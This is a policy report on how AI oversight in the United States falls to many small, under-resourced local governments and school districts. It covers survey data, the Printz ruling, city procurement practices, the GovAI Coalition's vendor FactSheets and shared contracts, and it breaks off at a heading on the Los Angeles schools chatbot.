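# AI Oversight That Depends on Many Small, Under-Resourced Local Authorities

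## How AI oversight comes to rest on small local bodies

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which AI systems people may use and on what terms, and dealing with the ones that cause harm. National governments and large states write some of the law, and AI companies write their own policies. Much of the practical work is done by local bodies, which are public authorities below the state or national level, such as town governments, school districts and county election departments. A town buys a chatbot to answer residents' questions about building permits, a school district renews a reading app that now includes an AI tutor, and a police department leases cameras that read number plates. Each time, a local employee has to judge whether the product is good enough and what to do if it isn't. That person may be a specialist in a large city, but in a small town it may be the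 clerk who also runs payroll and takes the minutes.

### The four tasks

AI oversight involves four tasks. Vetting means checking an AI product before a body buys it or lets its staff use it. Writing rules for use means deciding who may use the product, for which decisions and with which data, and when a person must check its output. Detection means noticing that an AI system, or content made with AI, has caused harm or broken a rule. Enforcement means investigating a breach and imposing a consequence, such as a cancelled contract or a fine.

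To vet the permit chatbot, a town's staff would ask it a few dozen questions, on fence heights or garage setbacks, and compare the answers with the local code. They would also check in the contract what the vendor may do with residents' messages. Their rules might require the chatbot to pass fee disputes to a person. Detection starts when a resident complains that the town has cited her for a fence the chatbot told her she could build. It succeeds only if somebody connects the complaint to the chatbot and can get the transcript, which may be on the vendor's servers. Enforcement would then mean demanding a fix, withholding payment or leaving the contract.

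The mix of oversight work differs from body to body. School districts mostly vet products and write rules. Election offices have to detect faked recordings and false claims that don't come from any product they bought. New York City enforces a law on private employers' use of hiring software.

Advice on writing AI rules tends to assume that a local government has a team to do it. In the U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026), a "core team" drafts the city's governance framework, takes it to the community and revises it, but a borough with a handful of employees has no such team.

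A good deal of AI use also bypasses vetting because nobody buys anything. Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026), in *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, surveyed small Pennsylvania governments and found that more than a quarter of respondents used personal, free accounts for work tasks. Only rules and training can influence what an employee does with a free chatbot in a browser. Unguided use is common outside Pennsylvania too. In a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of about 2,000 state and local government employees, 46 percent said they used AI tools at work, according to a summary published by ICMA, the International City/County Management Association. A researcher at the institute told ICMA that employees often do so without formal direction.

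### How many bodies there are, and how small

The United States had 91,438 local governments in 2025, 601 more than in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026). The Bureau counts only organised entities with governmental character and substantial autonomy.

| Type of local government | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Counties | 3,031 |
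| Municipalities | 19,489 |
| Townships | 16,184 |
| Independent school districts | 12,535 |
| Special districts | 40,199 |
| Total | 91,438 |

Special districts usually run one or a few services, such as water, fire protection or libraries. They are the largest group and appear least often in discussions of AI policy.

The number of school districts depends on what counts as a district. The Census Bureau counts 13,853 school systems, including 1,318 that belong to a city, county or other government. Education Week (2019), in an explainer since updated, gives 13,318 regular districts for 2022–23, excluding independent charter schools and regional service agencies. The widest count, 19,186 operating districts in 2023–24, comes from *Number of operating public elementary and secondary schools and districts*, a table from NCES, the federal education statistics office. All three counts are sound,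 but the widest is arguably the most useful for AI oversight, since a charter school that runs its own affairs also chooses its own software.

Election offices raise the same difficulty. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) puts the number of election jurisdictions above 10,000, while the commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), which summarises its national survey, covers 6,461. The gap probably arises because in some states a county answers the survey for all its townships. This fits the older breakdown in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013), where 5,312 of the 10,072 jurisdictions were townships in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Two-thirds of the 10,072 had fewer than 5,000 registered voters. That share is more than a decade old, but the township system remains. The commission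 still describes the smallest jurisdictions as towns with a few hundred voters, and the largest has over five million.

Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and nearly 90 percent of them have fewer than 10,000 residents, as Silva and colleagues note. That makes close to 2,300 small governments in one state, each of which can buy AI products on its own.

### Why the work lands there

Some AI oversight falls to local bodies because states can give towns, counties and districts duties by law. Elections are the longest-running example of such a duty. Every state has a chief election official, but in 36 states county governments have primary responsibility for overseeing elections, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2025). The federal Election Assistance Commission publishes guidance but has no regulatory power over elections. Ohio has done the same with AI in schools by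 requiring every district to have an AI policy. A duty that a higher level of government imposes without sending money to carry it out is called an unfunded mandate.

Local bodies also oversee AI because they buy it. The contract for a classroom chatbot or a license plate reader is usually between a vendor and one district or city. The buyer can refuse to sign until it sees test results, and its staff can watch how the product performs once it is in use. City and county services also strongly affect residents' health and safety, according to the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*, so a local purchase is often how an AI system first affects someone's benefits, child or water supply. But a buyer's leverage depends on the size of its order, and a borough of 3,000 people has little because a vendor can afford to lose its business.

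The Constitution bars the most obvious alternative, in which Congress would write one set of AI rules and order local officials to apply it. The governing decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Brady Act of 1993 called for a national system of instant background checks on handgun buyers. Until that system was ready, the Act ordered the chief law enforcement officer of each locality to make a reasonable effort, within five business days, to find out whether a proposed sale would be illegal. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz in Montana and Richard Mack in Arizona, sued, and the Court sided with them by five votes to four. It held that Congress may not command the states' officers, "or those of their political subdivisions, to administer or enforce a federal regulatory program".

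Three of the government's arguments in that case would come up again if Congress drafted a similar duty for AI. The government argued that the checks were a clerical task and involved no policymaking. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that deciding how many hours count as a reasonable effort is itself a policy decision. The same would be true of deciding what counts as a reasonable review of an AI product. The government also argued that the burden was small and temporary, but Scalia held that the Court should not weigh burdens at all, because the whole object of the law was to direct state officers. Finally, the government denied that the scheme blurred accountability. Scalia answered that members of Congress could take credit for solving a problem while states paid for the solution, and that the sheriff would be blamed for a wrongful refusal even if the error was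 in a federal database. The dissenters also distinguished states from municipalities, but the majority found the distinction irrelevant.

Congress can still regulate companies directly under the rule, so a federal law could bind AI vendors. The rule also does not exempt a town from federal laws of general application merely because the town is a government; the majority treated such laws as a separate question. A local body may also volunteer to carry out federal policy. Caminker, in *New York v. United States*, a reference entry on *Printz* and the 1992 case before it, concludes that Congress has ample authority to encourage states to carry out federal policy but limited authority to coerce them. Encouragement usually takes the form of federal money, services or expertise for local bodies, which the national government can also withdraw. *Printz* protects states from Congress but does not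 protect towns from their states. Montana law at the time forbade counties and other local governments to regulate handgun sales, which is part of why Printz said he could not run the federal checks even if he wanted to.

### What capacity consists of

Capacity is the staff time, expertise, money, legal power and access to information that a body can bring to a task. These five parts are worth considering separately because improving one often does not improve the others. A grant can pay a consultant to review a school chatbot, but it cannot make the vendor hand over its test results if the contract gives the district no right to them. A training course improves a clerk's judgement but takes up a day of her working week.

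The four tasks also need different resources. Vetting requires mainly expertise and information, and rule-writing requires staff time and some legal knowledge. Detection depends almost entirely on information, and so on who receives complaints, who can read the logs, and who compares notes with the next town. Enforcement depends first on legal power, so a district that catches a vendor in a breach but lacks that power may have no remedy except to stop using the vendor.

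Information is the hardest thing for a local authority to get when it buys an AI product. The vendor knows what data trained the product, where it failed in testing and which other customers have complained, while the buyer mostly knows what the vendor tells it. A similar information asymmetry can arise within a single local government. In *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use*, Horner, Walthall and colleagues (2025) surveyed officials in Michigan jurisdictions that pay for policing. Of these officials, 51 percent did not know whether their police used or planned to use predictive policing tools, 44 percent did not know about facial recognition and 36 percent did not know about number-plate readers. Some of that uncertainty concerned future plans, so the figures overstate how little officials knew about current use. Still, police chiefs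 and sheriffs gave clearer answers, with 26 percent saying their agencies used plate readers, 10 percent facial recognition and 3 percent predictive tools. The officials who hold the budget, and who would normally write the rules, knew less about the tools than the departments using them.

### What the surveys found

*How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026), written on behalf of the National League of Cities, an association of American municipalities, reports that 96 percent of mayors are interested in using AI but only 10 percent have assigned staff to it. It also reports that 9 percent of local governments have a formal AI policy and that 38 percent of local technology leaders say their organisations are not prepared to use AI safely and effectively. The figures come from three surveys, each of a different group, and one no longer means what it did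 in the original survey.

The 96 percent almost certainly comes from the survey in Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, where it describes city staff around the world. Of the 80 mayors in that survey, 78 percent were interested or extremely interested. The 38 percent comes from a 2024 Public Technology Institute survey of more than 200 local IT executives. American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024) words that result more harshly than Jordan does, as "not prepared at all". Another 46 percent called themselves somewhat prepared. The 9 and 10 percent match the results in ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, which surveyed American city and county managers in April and May 2024. The contrast between 96 and 9 therefore compares city employees worldwide with American managers, and the 9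 percent figure is more than two years old.

The ICMA survey drew 635 responses, most of them from chief administrators or their deputies. Of the 619 who answered the question on action, 9.0 percent had an organisation-wide AI policy or strategy, 10.3 percent had hired or appointed staff to guide AI, 4.5 percent had run organisation-wide training, and 69 percent had taken none of the listed actions. Respondents could pick up to three barriers to adopting AI. Of the 574 who did, 76.5 percent chose lack of awareness or understanding, 53.3 percent chose too few trained staff, and 39.5 percent chose money.

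Two smaller surveys also found that more respondents cited a lack of expertise than a lack of money. Silva and colleagues, from the University of Pittsburgh institute Pitt Cyber and a training nonprofit called the Local Government Academy, surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption, and 38 percent named budget. The difference is only about four people, and the researchers describe the sample as self-selected and not nationally representative. Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, surveyed 54 municipal officials. According to sponsored content that ICMA published, 63 percent cited limited expertise or staffing and 41 percent cited funding. The agreement across all three surveys is some reassurance that the order is right, but it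 is less certain that the order holds for oversight, since all three asked about obstacles to using AI. ICMA's list of barriers also left out vendors' failure to disclose information, so managers could not select it.

In Tyler's survey, a third of respondents reported a defined AI policy or governance framework, far more than ICMA's 9 percent, and another 30 percent were developing one. Some of the rise is probably real, since interest has grown since 2024, but Tyler is a vendor, and its respondents are likely to be keener on technology than most towns. By contrast, two-thirds of the Pennsylvania respondents used generative AI at least monthly for work, and the majority had no policy on it. Croce and Siddiki's *What Municipalities Really Want* surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many of them from rural towns and villages. One-third reported that their governments already used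 AI tools, according to *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC).

The Pennsylvania respondents wanted basic training and examples from similar governments in their own region. They ranked written guidance well below live exchange with peers. They also wanted help writing a use policy, which is slightly at odds with the paper's remark that local governments do not want another framework. A short policy they could adapt, with someone available to explain it, would seem to meet both wishes.

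### Why the smallest places are the least measured

Even the Pennsylvania survey mostly reached places above 5,000 people. Alton Henley, a business dean at a Maryland college, estimates that about three-quarters of American municipalities have fewer residents than that. In Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own*, he explains why surveys tend to miss them. Professional associations survey their members, and most small towns do not belong. The questionnaires are emailed to city managers, but many small towns have no city manager and may have no government email system. The small towns that do reply tend to be well run, so surveys probably overstate what the rest can do.

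ICMA's own figures contradict Henley's best-known number, that only 12 respondents to the 2024 ICMA survey came from places under 5,000 people. ICMA reports that just under 10 percent of its 635 responses, or about 60, came from communities under 2,500. The 12 may refer to a narrower subset of the responses, since Henley says that 83 percent of these towns called AI a priority and 92 percent already used it, which match 10 and 11 out of 12. Sixty is still a small sample. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this one was not random.

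For better measurement, Henley proposes drawing a national sample from the Census of Governments instead of membership lists and contacting towns through several channels, which would cost roughly $200,000 and take about nine months. Michigan already does something similar. Horner and colleagues use a survey sent to all 1,856 general-purpose local governments in the state, and 1,307 of them, including places with fewer than 1,500 residents, answered in spring 2024. According to the *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey Homepage* (2026) from CLOSUP, the University of Michigan centre that runs the survey, 72 percent of jurisdictions responded in spring 2026. Adding a few questions on AI policies and vendors to a survey like that would provide more information than another poll of association members.

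### Two illustrative calculations

The two simple calculations below show what is at stake when thousands of small bodies do the same work separately. The inputs are invented, except for the number of municipalities in Pennsylvania.

If all 2,555 municipalities each spent 40 hours, one person's working week, reviewing the same AI product, they would use 2,555 × 40 = 102,200 hours, or about 49 staff-years at 2,080 working hours a year. If instead a single team spent 200 hours reviewing it for all of them, and each municipality then spent 4 hours fitting the result to its own rules and contract, the total would be 200 + (2,555 × 4) = 10,420 hours, or about 5 staff-years. A shared service is a team or tool that does a task for many local bodies, funded jointly by them or by a higher level of government.

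Nearly all of the remaining work is local. If the central team took 2,000 hours instead of 200, the total would rise only to 12,220 hours, a little under 6 staff-years. If each town needed 20 hours of adaptation instead of 4, it would rise to 51,300 hours, almost 25 staff-years. A shared review written as a dense technical report could therefore lose nearly half of the saving if it took towns that long to adapt. The calculation also assumes that every town would otherwise spend 40 hours on its own review, which many small towns would never have done. Pooling doesn't save these towns time, but it gives them a review they would otherwise lack. It also means that if the central team misses a fault, all 2,555 municipalities miss it.

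The second calculation concerns detection. Suppose 100 bodies use one product that has a fault, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of noticing it each year. The chance that none of them notices is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 87 percent. As a group, the bodies are therefore fairly good at detecting the fault, but only if they share what they find. Without shared reports, each body still has only a 2 percent chance, and the one or two that notice fix their own problem or complain to the vendor while the rest carry on as before. If only one in four of the bodies that notice the fault files a report the others can see, the chance of at least one visible report falls to about 39 percent.

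The 87 percent figure also assumes that the bodies notice faults independently, which is untrue when they share a blind spot. They read the same vendor documentation, lack the same logs and hire from the same small pool of generalists. Suppose that half of all faults are invisible to every local body, and that each body has a 4 percent chance of noticing any of the others. The average chance per body is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of the hundred notices a given fault drops to about 49 percent. If all hundred always notice the same faults, it drops to 2 percent. Small caseloads also create shared blind spots. If a screening tool wrongly flags one group of residents slightly more often than another, the difference may show only across thousands of decisions, and a town that makes a dozen a year will never see it. Sharing reports cannot help, because no town has anything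 to report. Somebody would have to collect the decisions from many towns and examine them together.

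## City and county buyers and the questionnaire they share

Most American cities buy their AI from companies, under decades-old purchasing rules that cover everything from pencils to school buses. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities about this process between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in information technology (IT) or innovation departments. All seven cities were already using AI from vendors, for jobs such as translation and reading license plates, and five could not build AI themselves.

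The sample leans towards large cities. The researchers recruited through their professional contacts and those contacts' introductions, because city staff were more willing to talk openly to people they had some link to. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. Only three worked in "small" cities, defined here as those with fewer than 200,000 residents, which includes nearly every American municipality. A borough of 3,000 people probably has wider gaps in vetting than these interviews show, although a town hall with six employees may find it easier to know what software they all use.

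### A purchase that goes through every step

Cities that make vendors compete for a contract tend to follow a process that Johnson and colleagues break into six steps, though not every city used all six. If a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about building permits, for example, staff plan the purchase and write a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out what the city needs and invites vendors to bid. A panel of employees scores the proposals, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. Some city councils have to approve every contract, which gives residents a chance to object, while others have no vote. The vendor then sets up the product, staff start using it, and someone is supposed to monitor it until the contract ends.

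One procurement specialist showed the researchers the scores from a past technology purchase. Ten employees had scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met, compared scores and chose three vendors for live demonstrations.

A city could vet AI at several points in this process. The RFP can include questions about training data, the scorecard can award points for test results, and the contract can require the vendor to report failures. But the usual criteria for software are security, ease of use, simple setup and compatibility with the city's other systems. A chatbot could do well on all four and still give residents the wrong setback requirement for a garage. One interviewee's team had recently bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

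The questions a city asks vendors also depend on which offices it already has. Cities with a privacy programme tended to put privacy staff on AI work, and one of those employees said her office's focus on privacy led her to ask vendors about training data and consent. Employees of cities without privacy or surveillance policies were considerably more positive about AI for policing and "smart city" sensors. A town with no privacy officer is therefore likely to miss some questions, whatever its staff think of AI.

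Another weakness is that a city has to sign a contract before it can find out how the system behaves with its own residents and records, because vendors keep the working product behind a paywall. After harms came to light, three of the employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city struggling to reach a vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

After the sale, vendors often provided no performance evaluations. Staff in one city with a gunshot detection system got neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so they invented their own metrics. Four employees, all in cities of more than 500,000 people, described doing evaluations like this themselves. Seven others thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job.

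### Purchases that skip most of the steps

A cost threshold is an amount below which employees can buy things at their own discretion, usually with a government purchasing card. Thresholds save staff from running a competition for small purchases such as office supplies. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that thresholds sort purchases by risk, using price as a proxy. That is sensible for buildings and vehicles, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A $30 monthly subscription costs $360 a year, far below any likely threshold, and a caseworker could use it to summarise every file on her desk.

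Free tools fall below every spending threshold for review. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that recorded people without proper consent, and an IT leader there worried that it could pass residents' information to the vendor. He also said that his department had little control over purchases below a five-figure sum and often learned of them only afterwards. Donated tools can avoid review in the same way. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its predictive policing technology to New Orleans as a philanthropic donation. Another city centrally reviews anything that involves an outside company, including donations.

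The other main way around the process is cooperative purchasing, or piggybacking, in which a city adopts a contract that another government has already negotiated with the vendor instead of running its own competition. For a small town, this may be the only affordable way to buy from a large vendor on decent terms. However, the cities in the study often did not reopen these contracts to add terms about AI. If the first buyer signed in 2021 without considering AI, a town that piggybacks in 2026 gets a contract with no AI terms. Any vetting the first buyer did was also for its own needs. A chatbot that a county tested on property tax questions may do badly on questions about a borough's fence rules.

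Vendors also added AI features to products that cities already had under contract, and six of the employees described struggling to turn these features off. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. The city could do without Zoom, but it would be much harder to drop the system that runs payroll.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. Their 19 interviews show clearly that such purchases happen and matter, but are too few to establish what share of purchases takes each route. Cities would also struggle to work out the shares. In one city, an employee told the researchers that the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said that it had.

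### Reviews that cover free tools too

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review that IT staff run separately from purchasing. An employee who wants a tool submits a form or support ticket, and a reviewer considers the risks before the employee starts using it. The review applies at any price, so it can cover free chatbots.

The companion guide for local governments in *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) describes some inexpensive ways to oversee the AI that governments buy and use. One city added a box to its purchasing software that employees tick if a purchase involves AI, and the software sends those requests to trained reviewers. Another keeps a list of approved tools that staff can use without asking again. A third surveyed its employees anonymously about the AI they already used, so that nobody would fear punishment for answering.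 The guide also recommends contract language that requires vendors to tell the city when they add AI to a product and to let the city opt out.

Reviewers save time by giving low-risk tools a quick look. The guide describes a method based on how badly a system could harm someone and whether that person can opt out of it. A grammar checker would pass quickly, while an algorithm that decides who gets a public service would get a full review. The permit chatbot would probably fall in between, since a resident can still ring the permit office but may not realise she needs to.

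A review protects residents only if the reviewer can stop a purchase. One IT director told Johnson and colleagues about a vendor that called basic facts about its model's performance "proprietary". She refused the purchase under a council policy that made AI review a required approval. Reviewers in some other cities had no such authority, and purchases went ahead even when the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Adopting such a policy takes a council vote and some drafting, which fairly small places can manage.

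Vendors refused requests for many kinds of information, including whether they would train their models on city data. Three employees, all in cities of more than half a million people, had asked unsuccessfully for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. A small borough is unlikely to do better. Even when vendors did answer, staff often lacked the expertise to judge the answer. A privacy specialist in a large city said that her department asked vendors for performance figures but could not tell whether the figures were good.

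### The GovAI Coalition

San José, California, ran into the same problem in 2023, when companies hesitated to answer its staff's questions about privacy and data use, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. Staff in other governments told San José they had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023 and became the GovAI Coalition. It went public on March 13, 2024, with a set of templates that any public body could use.

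The Coalition grew quickly at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) put it at more than 150 local, county and state agencies in March 2024, in an analysis that one of San José's AI staff helped to write. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted over 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members by August 2025. In April 2026 it had more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. That is impressive for a group that cannot compel anyone. Even so, not all its member agencies are American local governments, and those that are make up at most about 1 percent of the country's total.

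City and county buyers share a questionnaire, expecting that vendors will find it harder to ignore a question if hundreds of customers ask it in the same words. Their main tool is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* opens with the product's purpose, where vendors should list each function with its settings and defaults. Later questions cover the system's training data, its performance, any independent evaluations and how customers can monitor it in use.

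The Coalition also offers a model AI policy, a governance handbook, an impact assessment form, an incident response plan and a vendor agreement. The agreement is a contract addendum that requires the vendor to fix AI failures and let the customer audit performance. Most of the cities in the procurement study adopted only parts of these templates.

The Coalition has a starter guide that takes small governments from nothing to a working AI policy in seven steps. Existing staff serve as the cybersecurity, legal, purchasing and technology leads, and a volunteer becomes the "AI Expert", who need not know much about AI at the start. The guide sensibly lets one person hold several roles, but in a town with one clerk, she would hold all five. The templates save her the drafting, but she still has to read them. None of the eight agencies on the Coalition's board, as San José lists it, is a small town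 like hers. The board has six cities, a state revenue department and the transit agency for the Portland, Oregon, area. The smallest of the cities, Bellevue, Washington, has about 150,000 residents.

San José has done much of the Coalition's work. On April 7, 2026, its council voted unanimously to turn the Coalition into an independent nonprofit. The city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, told the council that being a city project limited the Coalition's ability to grow and raise money. The Packard Foundation, a private charity, is paying for the change, which Tawfik expected to take about nine months. San José will have no reserved seat on the new board. Independence seems wise because a shared service that relies on one city's staff can end when that city cuts its budget, but the Coalition will then depend on donors.

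### What vendors wrote on the form

Vendors send their completed FactSheets to the Coalition, which keeps them in a registry that members can search. To find out how useful the forms are, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 FactSheets for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). Vendors had submitted these by October 2025 for products sold to American local governments. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They worked closely with the Coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, so the study was a sympathetic one.

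Two of the researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, and 3 means substantive disclosure. Vendors did best at describing the product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3. Many of these clearly explained what the tool was meant to do, such as helping staff process permits or spotting run-down buildings.

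Answers about training data and performance were much less detailed. The table shows the scores on both, with an example of each from Kuehnert and colleagues. The 7 and the 18 come from subtracting the other scores from 39.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 forms, such as one for data "collected with proprietary methods" | 21 forms, such as one that claimed high accuracy and gave no figure |
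| 2 | 10 forms, such as one for a chatbot trained on its customers' public web pages | 18 forms, such as one that gave 79.5 percent precision but no test method |
| 3 | 7 forms, such as one for a writing tool trained on a random sample of free users' text | None |

Kuehnert and colleagues count 21 lowest scores on performance but at one point give the number as 22, which would leave 17 forms with a score of 2. By either count, more than half of the vendors reported no performance results. Eighteen of the 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure for it.

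Vendors also gave little information about governance. When asked about their strategy for responsible AI, many left the field empty, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

The best answers are useful in ways a buyer might not expect. The writing tool in the table scored 3 because its vendor explained that it trains on text from free, non-business accounts after removing identifying details. A city can learn from this answer that employees who use the free version at work may be supplying the vendor with training data.

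The figures that vendors did report are hard to use. One form claimed 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", and none of the evaluations used a public set of test questions. Suppose a vendor tests a chatbot on 80 simple questions about things like opening hours and 20 questions about permits. It gets 78 of the simple questions and 12 of the permit questions right, so the vendor can truthfully report 90 percent. In a town where 70 of every 100 questions are about permits, the same chatbot would get about 71 right. The buyer could not have predicted this without knowing what was in the test.

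Some vendors answered the question about performance with business results. One said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure would be useful to a finance director, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true. The rubric was new, and the researchers had to decide which of its criteria fitted which questions on the form. The scores probably overstate how much the industry discloses, because every vendor in the sample had volunteered to fill in a FactSheet, and vendors that refuse would presumably disclose less.

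### Why the answers read like marketing

The registry serves partly as advertising for vendors. The Coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable list, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted exposure and a chance to stand out from competitors, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on the form. These aims shape the answers. One vendor wrote that its system could "revolutionize government operations", and another described its product as tireless and patient.

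Vendors are also less candid when their answers may be published. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, carried a notice that the answers would go into the registry and might become public. Vendors believed that competitors could use public-records requests to get anything they wrote to a government, and one said that its methods were its "edge". Small firms without lawyers have reason to be careful about what they disclose.

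Vendors often can't answer questions about training data because many of them build their products on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI, and cannot see what data trained it. Some interviewees suggested adding standard options for the common models, since so many vendors use the same ones. That would save work but would not give the buyer any more information, because the company that knows what data trained the model hasn't filled in the form.

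A public list also puts honest vendors at a disadvantage. A vendor that reports 79.5 percent accuracy is listed beside one that claims "high accuracy", and a hurried reader may well prefer the second. Vague answers on the FactSheet carry no penalty, so vendors have an incentive to give them. The interviews are probably a better guide to small vendors than to large ones, since none of the nine interviewees came from a company with more than 200 people. Large software firms need exposure less and may have other reasons for saying little.

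Some buyers don't want the technical detail either. One agency interviewee, a finance specialist in a city of just over 20,000 people, had no interest in how the AI was programmed, only in "how does it solve the problem?" The city was the smallest place in the study. This is only one interview, but it fits what most small governments would have time for.

### Complete is not the same as correct

According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the Coalition mainly checks that submitted forms are complete and leaves each government to judge the accuracy and quality of the answers. Even the completeness check seems fairly light, given the empty fields and broken links.

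This is understandable because checking accuracy would mean getting access to every product, building tests for it and repeating them whenever the vendor changed the model. The Coalition is a network of public employees with other jobs, and it has no power to make a vendor cooperate. It also never meant the form to allow a full inspection. Its open letter describes FactSheets as evidence that a system suits an agency's needs and is safe to use there, without enough detail to reproduce the system.

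Johnson and colleagues note that efforts to reform AI purchasing have also deliberately let each city decide what counts as "good enough." That respects local choice, since a city may accept errors in a tool that sorts pothole reports but not in one that ranks benefit claims. However, several of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed had asked for clear thresholds and someone to vet products for them.

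The FactSheet gives agencies a shared set of questions, but each buyer still has to check the answers. The Coalition can distribute information about a product, but it lacks the testing team that a pooled review for all of Pennsylvania's municipalities would need. The result could be slightly worse than having no form if a town clerk sees a product in the registry and assumes the Coalition has approved it. Agencies already use security certifications as a rough sign of quality, and no comparable certificate exists for bias or accuracy.

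The interviewers asked participants about a badge or "stamp of approval" that would reward vendors for better FactSheets. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the Coalition not base any certification on the FactSheets alone. That seems right, because a badge for detailed answers would reward good writing unless someone checked the claims.

### What the form is still good for

Vendors and agencies both described the FactSheet as an early step in a longer relationship, during which the vendor's answers improved. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form to trip it up. The two then worked together to improve the system.

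A vague answer can also show a buyer what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process". The buyer can ask who does the review, how many cases they see in an hour and how often they overrule the system. The buyer can also learn from a vendor's failure to answer these questions.

The form is also useful for early screening, because the best answers are about what the product is for. A county looking for a tool to translate notices can rule out a dozen unsuitable products in an afternoon.

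These uses take time, however, and they favour buyers who are good at follow-up questions. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend adding independent audits, trial runs and direct testing. A big city can do some of that, but a township with no IT department can do hardly any. The researchers also suggest that governments share their experiences of a product with each other, which suits small places better. If the first county to buy a chatbot posted the vendor's replies to its follow-up questions beside the FactSheet, the next fifty buyers could start from those answers. They would also learn which claims had turned out to be wrong, something vendors have no reason to report.

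A buyer can also give the FactSheet some legal force by attaching it to the contract and having the vendor promise that the answers are true, which makes a false answer a breach. This works only for purchases with a negotiated contract, so it doesn't cover free tools or most piggybacked deals.

### Shared contracts

The Coalition also runs an AI Contract Hub for cooperative purchasing with Pavilion, a company that helps governments find contracts they can share. The hub offers agreements that other bodies can use, as well as templates and guidance (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). By August 2025, members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts, and the Coalition listed over 50 as available in the hub.

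A shared contract lets later buyers use the first buyer's competitive bidding, price and legal drafting. For a town without a lawyer, the drafting may be the most valuable of these. Whether later buyers can also rely on the first buyer's vetting depends on what vetting it did and whether they can see it. The contract records what the parties agreed, but it usually leaves out the test results and any doubts the first buyer's staff had about the product.

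The North Central Texas Council of Governments, a regional association of local governments around Dallas and Fort Worth, also has cooperative contracts for AI. A regional council can ask vendors harder questions than a single town could, because the winner gains access to many customers at once. The council has the most leverage before it awards the contract, so it would need to demand test results and the right to audit by then. If it compares only prices and qualifications, it saves each town paperwork, but every town that buys under the contract still has to find out whether the product works.

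State deals can have the same gap. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a June 2026 agreement between the state and Anthropic that lets state and local agencies buy the company's AI assistant, Claude, at a discount through a new state portal. State agencies get it at half price, along with training and technical support. Such a deal makes a well-known tool cheaper and could draw employees away from free accounts, which would be an improvement. But the discount does not help a town decide which tasks to trust Claude with.

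New York's county association, NYSAC, had an AI assessment dashboard by February 2026. Assessments can go further than a contract if someone has tried the product and every county can see the result. If vendors write the entries, or counties repeat what vendors told them, the dashboard is closer to the FactSheet registry. A county using it should therefore check who made each assessment, when, and on which version of the product. AI products change so often that even a careful test from the previous year may describe a version the vendor no longer sells.

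The Coalition does have one resource that clearly pools checked work, a collection of about 26,900 pairs of translated terms in 15 languages. Nine agencies contributed the pairs from wording that governments have approved. A town that needs the Vietnamese for "variance hearing" can reuse another agency's translation, and it can test an AI translator against the same pairs before buying it. Testing a chatbot this way would require a shared bank of residents' questions with correct answers. Answers about state law or voting by post would be the same across a state, so one team could write them for every town. Each town would have to add its own answers on fence heights and fees, which its staff already know.

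## The Los Angeles schools chatbot and the vetting of classroom AI

School districts buy software much as cities do, but the software often handles children's records. The best-known failure so far was in the Los Angeles Unified School District, the country's second largest, which paid about $3 million for a chatbot and switched it off within months of the launch.

### From contract to collapse

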